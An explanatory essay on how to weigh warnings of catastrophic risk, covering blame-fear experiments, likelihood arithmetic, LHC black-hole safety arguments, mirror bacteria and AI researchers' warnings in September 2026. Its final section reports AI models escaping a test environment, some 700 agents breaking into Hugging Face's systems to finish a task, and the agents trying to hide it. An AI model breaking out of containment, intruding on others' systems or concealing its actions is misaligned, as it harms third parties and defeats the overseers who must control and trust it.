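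People with relevant jobs gave similar answers. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The policymakers were more inclined to stay anonymous when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The difference was small (3.87 against 4.14 on a five-point scale), and they leaned towards signing the article in both cases, if higher scores meant signing, as they appear to. In a further study, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely but moderate one (3.56 against 2.96). The study did not measure how many AI researchers have kept quiet.

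All these people were responding to an imagined situation. Evidence from people who report hazards for a living is more limited, but consistent with these results. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 24 of 56 field epidemiologists said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on whether outbreaks were reported. Some of that fear is about correct reports, because local officials may be blamed for failing to prevent the outbreak, and a correct report could then harm them more than a mistaken one.

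Forecasters interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) also mentioned the reputational damage from a wrong forecast. One added that people might accuse a forecaster who was right of having caused the event. Another recalled a mass vaccination against an epidemic that never developed, and placed it under George W. Bush, though it sounds like Gerald Ford's swine flu campaign. If so, that false alarm was still hurting forecasters' reputations decades later.

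### What fear does to silence and to warnings

If fear of blame keeps some alarmed experts quiet, a listener can infer less from silence. How that fear affects the warnings experts do give depends on who stays quiet. Take again the expert who becomes alarmed 80% of the time if a hazard is real and 10% of the time if it is not, with a prior probability of 1% that it is real. Suppose half of the justified alarms rest on strong evidence, but only a tenth of the mistaken ones do.

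| Alarmed experts who stay silent | Warning if real | Warning if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Half, at random | 40% | 5% | 8 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Those with weak evidence | 40% | 1% | 40 | 29% | 0.6% |
| Those with strong evidence | 40% | 9% | 4.4 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

Fear of blame makes experts' silence less reassuring in every case. A listener who hears no warning gives the hazard about three times the probability they would if nobody feared blame. A warning becomes much stronger evidence if fear mainly silences experts who know little, but its strength doesn't change if fear silences experts at random.

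One of the studies by Caviola and colleagues supports the third row. People were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see in the sky. But strong evidence can be hard to display. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, points out that catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be novel, with little data, so scientists have to speculate to identify them. Those who try may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. The best-informed people may also have the most to lose. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models advisers who recommend risky projects and finds that those with better reputations become more cautious. If the same applies to warnings, the last row may be closer to the truth in some fields.

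Fear of blame also makes confident experts more likely to speak up. An expert who thinks a hazard has a 5% chance of happening expects to look foolish for warning about it, while one who puts the chance at 90% expects to be proved right. If only the second speaks, the public hears a probability far above the field's overall estimate. Listeners should then take the warning seriously without adopting the warner's probability.

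### The first warner and the signatures that follow

People in the experiments were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale hazard if others had already done so. A lone warner takes all the blame if nothing happens, while later warners share it. A speculative hazard makes the lone warner's position worse because the audience has only the warner's judgement to go on. Caviola and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the people who thought the hazard most likely, or who minded blame least, spoke first. Their warnings made it easier for others to join in, which led to a cascade of warnings.

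Some of the later signatories in the cascade may have been alarmed all along and had been waiting for others to speak up. Their signatures are as strong evidence as the first, provided they reached their view independently. Others may sign because respected colleagues have signed. Suppose that, once a letter exists, everyone who is alarmed signs it, and so do half of those who are not. A colleague's probability of signing is then 90% if the hazard is real and 55% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. If a first warning has raised a listener's belief to 7.5%, a second signature raises it to about 12%, whereas an independent second warning would have raised it to 39%.

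To tell the two kinds of signatory apart, a listener would need to know what they thought before the letter appeared. A dated memo or an earlier private survey would help. Refusals also become more informative. In this example, a colleague's refusal to sign lowers the odds of the hazard by the same factor as silence did when nobody feared blame, because colleagues who are alarmed no longer have a reason to hide it.

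Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously, with their evidence and some details of their expertise made public. This would encourage warnings from experts who keep quiet for fear of blame, but it would also let through any poorly founded warnings that this fear prevents. Caviola has also suggested that institutions routinely ask experts to list the risks they see, with a probability for each. An expert who answers a request is less exposed to blame than one who volunteers a warning.

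### How much a quiet outcome should cost a warner

Participants had good reason to expect blame. In another of the ten studies, people considered the decision to warn less justifiable if the hazard did not occur than if it did. A sample of judges and lawyers showed the same pattern. This is outcome bias, the same error as calling the evacuation of Guadeloupe a mistake because no magma emerged.

Bias can make people think less of a warner after a quiet outcome, but the outcome is also evidence about the warner's judgement, and a listener can work out how strong it is. Suppose a warner gives each of ten independent hazards a 5% chance, and none occurs. If the warner's figures were right, the probability of that was 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If a rival who gave each hazard 0.5% was right, the probability was 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95. The odds therefore shift towards the rival by a factor of only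 1.6. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now give the warner a 39% chance of being the better judge.

If the warner had said 50% each time, the probability of ten quiet outcomes would have been about 1 in 1,000, and the record would favour the rival by about 970 to 1. A warner who said 50% would therefore lose nearly all credibility, while the original warner would lose only a little, even though both have a false alarm ratio of 100%.

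If one of the ten hazards had occurred, the record would have favoured the warner who said 5% by 6.6 to 1, even though the other nine had not. The calculation also depends on the hazards being independent. If all ten warnings rested on one theory, so that either all the hazards would occur or none would, ten non-occurrences would count as one and favour the rival by only 1.05 to 1.

People who heard "a pandemic is coming" with no probability attached may judge the speaker as if they had been told 90%, even if the speaker had 5% in mind. Caviola and colleagues found that stating the probability partly protects the warner. When a hazard had not occurred, participants considered the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warner had called it unlikely but worth addressing.

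That protection may come with a loss of credibility. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked 389 policymakers to rate two statements from an imagined United Nations climate report, such as a 5% chance of warming by at least 6.3°F and a 95% chance of warming by at least 3.8°F. The policymakers found the 5% statement less credible, as did 308 judges and lawyers, and 201 doctors reacted the same way to a medical estimate. The differences were modest, at 0.26 to 0.59 standard deviations, but a low probability seems to make people doubt whoever gives it. In another experiment, with 799 people, the gap narrowed when each statement contained a second, more extreme probability. An expert might therefore be more credible saying "a 5% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of ten million" than giving the 5% alone, though none of these experiments tested a warning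 about an unprecedented hazard.

### Do past failed alarms discredit the next one?

Critics of AI warnings often cite earlier warnings that did not come true. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) quotes a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably" towards nuclear war. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) adds failed promises from the technology industry, including Bill Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that people who work in AI have mostly made wrong predictions.

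The ten-hazard calculation supports part of this argument. Morgenthau called a catastrophe inevitable rather than giving it a 5% chance, and a forecaster who does that should lose nearly all credibility when decades pass without it. Gates's forecast is a fair reason to distrust the dates technologists predict. But these forecasts should mainly discredit the people who made them. A critic who uses them to discredit an AI researcher's estimate of 10% has to argue that the same habits of thought produced that estimate.

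A long list of failed alarms could support that argument by suggesting that prominent people often become alarmed without cause. But the list alone doesn't give a false alarm rate, because it leaves out the warnings that came true and the dangers that such people examined and dismissed. No list of predictions that civilisation would end could include a correct one. Some of the alarms may also have helped. Mueller agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and people rarely decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about.

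The blogger Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that, likewise, the safety of earlier, smaller AI models does not refute people who worried about them and now worry about larger ones, because AI has to become dangerous at some level of ability.

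A calculation shows what the patient got right and wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some dose up to 1,000 mg is fatal, and that the fatal level, if there is one, is equally likely to fall in any of ten 100 mg steps. The first step then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. After nine harmless steps, the probability that any dose in the range is fatal has dropped from 50% to 9%, so the patient is right to worry less about the drug as a whole. But all of that 9% falls on the tenth step, which is almost twice as dangerous as the first.

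This works only if the danger grows. Alexander contrasts the doctor with "Penny Panic", who says before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. That danger doesn't grow from one election to the next, so every quiet term is evidence against Penny's warning. The strength of that evidence depends on the probability Penny gave. Someone who at first trusted Penny's estimate of 90% and a friend's estimate of almost zero equally would put the risk at 45%, and should lower it to 0.09% after three quiet terms. If Penny had said 2%, trust in Penny's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48.5%.

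People disagree partly about whether AI is more like the drug or the elections. AI systems are plainly becoming more capable, so their capacity for harm is growing, as Alexander assumes. But the chance of a catastrophe may not grow at the same pace, since defences may improve too. A critic who expects them to improve can accept the drug example and still count each uneventful new model as modest evidence against the warnings.

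### Can such a warner ever be caught out?

But this defence seems to excuse any number of failed alarms. Mueller complains that today's AI alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau. If they give humanity a 10% chance of being wiped out within a decade and it survives, they can claim to have been 90% right.

The alarmists could not fairly claim that. They gave a quiet decade a probability of 0.90, while someone who had put the chance of disaster at 1% would have given it 0.99, so the quiet decade would count against them, but only by 1.1 to 1. Mueller is right that one such outcome could hardly embarrass them. To favour the rival who said 1% by 20 to 1, it would take 32 independent forecasts of 10%, all with quiet outcomes. If the warner says 5% and the rival says 0.5%, it would take 65. Someone who attaches 5% to every conceivable disaster can therefore be shown to be wrong, but only if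 the audience keeps a list of the forecasts. This check is impossible for human extinction, because nobody can make 65 forecasts of it and wait for the results.

The audience may also have good reasons to stop responding to a warner it still believes. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, by Kat Woods, villagers hear the boy's estimate on two days, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. On the third day they stay at home, and a wolf eats them. They were wrong to think the two quiet days had refuted him, since a forecaster who says 5% each day should expect that result about 90% of the time. But a neighbour with little to lose, whose threshold for acting was above 5%, could reasonably have stayed at home even if the boy was honest.

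A reader's comment on the parable of the boy who cried wolf distinguishes a boy who says "5%" from one who shouts "wolf" whenever the chance reaches 5%. Villagers can check the accuracy of the first boy's forecasts and decide for themselves how high the chance must be before they act. They will reasonably learn to ignore the second boy, as people ignore an oversensitive car alarm.

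## Particle colliders and mirror bacteria, two hazards known only from argument

There is no track record to show whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth, or whether mirror bacteria, which no one has yet built, might spread across it. People who hear these warnings can judge only the argument and those making it. Most physicists who studied colliders said there was no danger, and the alarm came mainly from outsiders, whereas the warning about mirror bacteria came from specialists, including some who had hoped to build them.

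### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring 27 kilometres round at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It drives protons to almost the speed of light and smashes them together head-on. Before it started, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, examined four ways in which it might cause a disaster:

- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and a collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand and destroy everything.
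- Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, might break up the protons in ordinary matter.
- Strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in "strange" quarks, might turn the matter they touched into more strange matter.
- Microscopic black holes might sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it.

Their main reply was that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly hit the atmosphere, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the LHC's collision energy, without destroying it. That is about 100,000 times as many collisions as CERN planned for the LHC's lifetime. By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless LHC lifetimes would put the risk from one more below about 3 in 100,000.

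Nobody would be alive to observe a collision that had destroyed the Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But cosmic rays cause similar collisions in other stars, and astronomers would notice if stars kept disappearing. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe so far are equivalent to running the LHC's programme about 10³¹ times.

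### Black holes that move slowly

The cosmic-ray argument for the LHC's safety works only if cosmic-ray collisions resemble the LHC's, but their products can move at very different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so a black hole created in the collision would keep moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.

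For several years this did not seem to matter, because physicists had other reasons to dismiss black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a critical history by a law professor, describes how those reasons changed. In 1999, physicists assessing an earlier American collider found it far too weak to make a black hole and called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001, however, the physicist Steven Giddings and others calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN's 2003 safety study accepted this but relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed that evaporation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had supported the theory, co-wrote a paper that called evaporation an open question, although he still thought physics would have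 to be very odd for it not to happen.

Giddings then worked with CERN's Michelangelo Mangano on an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they first considered black holes with an electric charge. Electrical forces would slow these down, so the Earth would have stopped the lighter ones that cosmic rays made, and the Sun would have stopped the heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years. Neutral black holes remained a problem because neither the Earth nor the Sun could be relied on to stop them.

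If cosmic rays made stable black holes, some would have stopped inside white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, and consumed them. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a black hole would grow in the Earth and in a white dwarf, assuming the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. If the universe has eight or more dimensions, including time, a black hole would take about 100 billion years to threaten the Earth, far longer than the Sun will last. If it has six, that might take only tens of thousands of years. But in that case a typical white dwarf would have survived for only a few thousand years, and astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

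A black hole could threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime only if extra dimensions strengthened gravity at distances of more than about 20 nanometres. The white dwarf evidence rules out such strengthening at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, a range that includes every dangerous case.

Changing the reasons while keeping the conclusion can look suspicious. CERN wanted to run its machine, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review belonged to its theory division. If they would have called the LHC safe whatever they found, we learn little from their verdict, but we can still learn a great deal from their argument because it uses the ages of white dwarfs, which any astrophysicist can check.

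Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, tried to find a flaw in Giddings and Mangano's argument. He argued that black holes might be smaller than they had assumed, and might then pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered another of Plaga's objections within three weeks, but Johnson had found no reply to this one by late 2009. Plaga did not predict a disaster, but he suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps.

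The reassurance also grew stronger as it moved up through CERN, much as the swine flu warning had on its way to President Ford. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues, relying on that work, wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then declared that the evidence ruled out any possibility of danger.

Ellis told CERN staff that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, because everyone would then know within weeks that it was safe. But Johnson points out that a slowly growing black hole would go unnoticed for much longer. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who opposed the LHC, had calculated that the world might end little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC has run at close to full energy since 2015, which counts against Rössler's estimate but is almost no evidence against a black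 hole that would take 10,000 years to destroy the Earth.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A calculation may well produce such a number, but nobody should believe it as it stands, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is vastly greater. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

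P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The possible flaw then adds one in ten million to the risk, making the total about a hundred times the reported figure. Reducing the reported figure from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ would make almost no difference to the total.

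Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess of 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Physicists may make fewer errors, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. One influential safety argument for the American collider needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

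In 2005, when the American collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider safety arguments. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that we could not have observed its destruction. After correcting the reasoning, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

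That figure is the hardest to estimate, and the overall risk depends heavily on it. The table keeps the reported risk at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The last column multiplies the overall risk by the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 65,000 |
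| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 660 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 13 |

Ord and colleagues use 1,000 expected deaths as an example of a limit society might set for the LHC. The LHC would meet that limit in the lower two rows and exceed it in the top one. They thought it too bold to assume a low figure without a substantive argument, and wanted people from outside physics to help estimate the figure before the collider started.

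A sceptic could answer that if the whole safety argument failed, readers would return to what they believed about the risk before reading it. Someone who thinks new experiments hardly ever uncover forces that can destroy a planet would then choose the bottom row, and no record can show whether this person is right.

### Does this prove too much?

Ord and colleagues argue that the same formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, and that holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. The LHC is different because physicists had described specific ways it could do harm, while nobody had described a way that leaving it switched off could.

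The reply works for pencils but is less decisive for research in general. Cancelling an experiment could also carry a tiny risk, because its discoveries might help prevent a catastrophe. Listeners have to compare the two risks, and for most experiments they have no idea which is larger. The formula is therefore most useful when someone has named a mechanism and the only reason to ignore it is a very small calculated probability.

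Reassurance is still possible. A second argument, independent of the first and equally reliable, would leave a one in a million chance that both were flawed. In the original example, the overall risk would fall from one in ten million to about 1.1 in a billion. This is the best defence of the LHC reviews. Hawking's theory, the behaviour of charged black holes and the ages of white dwarfs are separate reasons for confidence, and all of them would have to fail for the reassurance to fail. But they are not fully independent, because the same few people developed or endorsed most of them.

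Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even someone who is 90% sure that their approach is wrong should give it some weight. In their example, the approach raises the estimate of a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, and that person would estimate the risk at about one in ten million.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror image of each. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip too many molecules at once, but chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA.

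In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They thought that creating one was at least a decade away.

The argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous begins with the immune system. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shape. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally lets immune cells display fragments of an invader, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might keep multiplying until they killed their host. They would not need special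 adaptation to humans, so they might also infect many other animals and perhaps plants.

The second part of the argument is about ecology. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many predators might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people.

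Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could then remove that safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could not protect whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues saw little benefit to offset these risks, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. They recommended that such chemistry continue.

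The weakest point is that the experiments tested mirror molecules, not mirror organisms. A living bacterium might provoke the immune system in ways that a single protein does not. It would also struggle to use most of the sugars and amino acids around it, and ordinary bacteria, which can use them, might outcompete it. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this handicap but argue that freedom from predators might outweigh it and that engineers could enable the bacteria to eat common sugars. They also describe their analysis as "necessarily uncertain" and give no probability of a catastrophe, so a reader cannot tell whether they had 1% or 50% in mind. Ford faced the same difficulty with the swine flu experts.

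### What giving up the research shows

Some of the 38 who issued the warning had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. The US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists discussed the idea with people in other fields. Two of the 38 wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

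The researchers' decision to give up on making mirror bacteria is weaker evidence that they believe their own warning than it sounds. The goal was at least ten years off, and they could use most of the same skills on ordinary synthetic cells, which the warning encourages. They also gained attention from a prominent article. Giving up a nearly finished project would have been a much larger sacrifice.

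Their decision to stop also does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is, only that they think it likely enough to justify stopping. If the benefits are small and the possible harm is enormous, a researcher who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 has as much reason to stop as one who puts it at 1 in 3.

Their change of mind is better evidence than their sacrifice. Most of the authors say they were sceptical at first, and those who wanted to build mirror bacteria had a reason to conclude that they were safe. People like this should be less likely to become alarmed by mistake. A reluctant researcher might become alarmed 60% of the time if the hazard was real but only 3% of the time if it was not. That is a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 8 in the earlier examples. If a listener's prior was 1%, this researcher's warning would raise it to about 17% instead of 7.5%.

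Those percentages are invented, and the 38 signatures should not count as 38 separate warnings, because the signatories wrote a single analysis together. The proportion of relevant people who agreed matters more. Here the group was small and easy to identify in advance. Adamala said, in an article quoted by Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, that virtually everyone in the group had agreed not to build mirror cells. Some may have agreed because refusing had become awkward.

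### Developments through 2026

After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that the risks would not be severe. The biologist John Glass, one of 38 scientists who had earlier warned about mirror life, later told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating it was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, but that preventing it was proving harder than people might expect.

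The discussion has since turned from whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous to how to stop anyone making them. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the US government to start on laws and treaties now because they take a long time, and to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms.

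This activity provides less independent confirmation than it might seem to. Matthew Nicotra co-wrote both the *Science* warning and the strategy. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the warning's authors. The argument would gain more credibility if outsiders tried to refute it and failed than if people who already accept it held another meeting.

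### Who carries the burden of proof?

Physicists defending the LHC could cite 10³¹ natural experiments that had caused no disaster. No mirror bacterium has ever existed in nature, so the absence of past disasters is no evidence about their safety. Anyone who wants to dismiss the warning about them has to rely on an argument about biology, which may be flawed.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that dismissing a possible catastrophe takes stronger support than raising it. Price, a philosopher, was criticizing a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but the principle is general. The worse the possible outcome, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse.

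Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

The formula from Ord and colleagues gives another reason for the asymmetry. Suppose building mirror bacteria would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe if the argument against them is sound, and a 0.1% chance if it is flawed. A listener who thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound should still put the chance at about 5%. Serious doubt about the alarm only halves the estimated risk, whereas a 1 in 1,000 doubt about the collider report multiplied the risk by a hundred. A critic who puts the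 chance of catastrophe below one in a million, but accepts that it is 10% if the critic is wrong, would have to be at least 99.999% sure of being right.

This asymmetry affects what to do, but it does not make the alarming claim more probable. A listener can think that mirror bacteria would very likely be harmless and still oppose building one, because the benefits are small. Weak evidence may also be enough to justify investigating a hazard without being enough to justify every precaution. Closing the LHC would have ended a major scientific programme, so it required a stronger case than checking its safety again.

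Price accepts that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He suggests relying on the expertise of those raising the concern. That helps to separate 38 specialists from a lone amateur, but it is a rough test, since Rössler had published more than 300 scientific papers and had held a professorial appointment in theoretical physics.

### Why worry gathers on obscure hazards

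Ben Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that people should expect to fear most the hazards they understand least. A thoughtful person who first hears of a serious candidate for human extinction might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being a major threat, which leaves a 90% chance that a clear understanding would show it is not one. Researchers who can study the hazard well therefore usually end up less worried, but if they can't, the estimate stays at 10%.

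If ten such hazards each have an independent 10% chance of being harmful, and researchers can fully investigate only five, the chance that all five are harmless is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the only hazards left to worry about are the five that nobody can analyse, even though they were no more dangerous to begin with. Garfinkel gives the example of overpopulation, which many serious people feared in the 1960s and 1970s but which looks like a much smaller threat in hindsight.

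Garfinkel does not conclude that the remaining worry is irrational. Someone who expects a clearer understanding to ease the worry should not lower their estimate in advance. If they start at 10%, the estimate would fall to zero nine times in ten and rise to 100% one time in ten, which still averages 10%. The starting estimate matters more than usual because there is little evidence to change it. One reader objected that 10% is far too high for most ideas that sound alarming at first. If 99 of every 100 such ideas would fall to 1% after study and the other would prove certain, the starting estimate should be about 2%.

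Fears about particle colliders mostly eased with study. Physicists could calculate and observe a great deal, and by 2008 they had more reason for confidence than in 2001, although the discovery that the LHC might make black holes had raised concern in between. The mirror bacteria analysis had the opposite effect on most of its authors, who started out sceptical and finished alarmed. If study usually reduces worry, a study that increases it deserves attention. But scientists who look into a frightening idea and find nothing rarely publish an article in *Science* about it, so the public mostly hears about the cases where worry grew.

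Biologists could learn more without building anything dangerous by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. A strong response in many species would make the central step of the warning much weaker. Critics would lose their best objection if many species failed to respond.

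## The warnings by AI researchers in September 2026

AI researchers gave their best-known warnings on social media, whereas scientists had argued about colliders and mirror bacteria mostly in journals. Many of the AI researchers worked for, or had just left, companies that were about to go public. In September 2026 one such warning received more than 115 million views. Because there were no past AI catastrophes to judge it by, much of the argument was about the researchers' motives.

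### What happened

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they must build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before someone less careful did. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

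Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

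AI executives then gave their own warnings. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "serious" risks, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, acknowledged that AI could go "very badly". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, pointed to a 2014 post in which he had said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. All three wanted development to slow down. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

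Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon wrote "could kill us all" without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave one with no upper limit, for a period that runs to 2036, not 2030. Merging the two into "insiders expect AI to kill everyone by 2030" produces a much stronger claim than either of them made. Hubinger's figure was not new. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.

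The best evidence available that month came from attacks by AI models rather than from testimony. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment. About 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to complete the test, and tried to hide what they had done. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks by their models. In every case the companies had removed safeguards to see what the models could do.

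These incidents make it more believable that AI systems will break rules to finish a task. They are weaker evidence that such systems could defeat every attempt to stop them. Much of this evidence was public before Coxon resigned, so a listener who had taken it into account in August should not have counted it again in September when Coxon and Marks mentioned it.

### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon left after four. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he says he therefore has nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. The company was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have earned him a great deal. But neither Axios nor Nolan says how many shares he would have received. Without that number,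 nobody can check whether he gave up more than an insincere person would have gained from the attention.

He also kept his shares in OpenAI, and it is hard to say whether that should count for or against his warning. The warning would have raised the shares' value if frightening claims make AI look powerful and valuable, but lowered it if such claims lead to a pause or strict regulation.

The timing of Coxon's resignation is more informative, and the simplest explanation for it is that he meant what he wrote. If he had cared mainly about money, he could have waited until November, collected the shares and then resigned with the same message. Leaving early may have made a better story, and Axios did put the lost shares in its headline, but few people would give up that much money for publicity.

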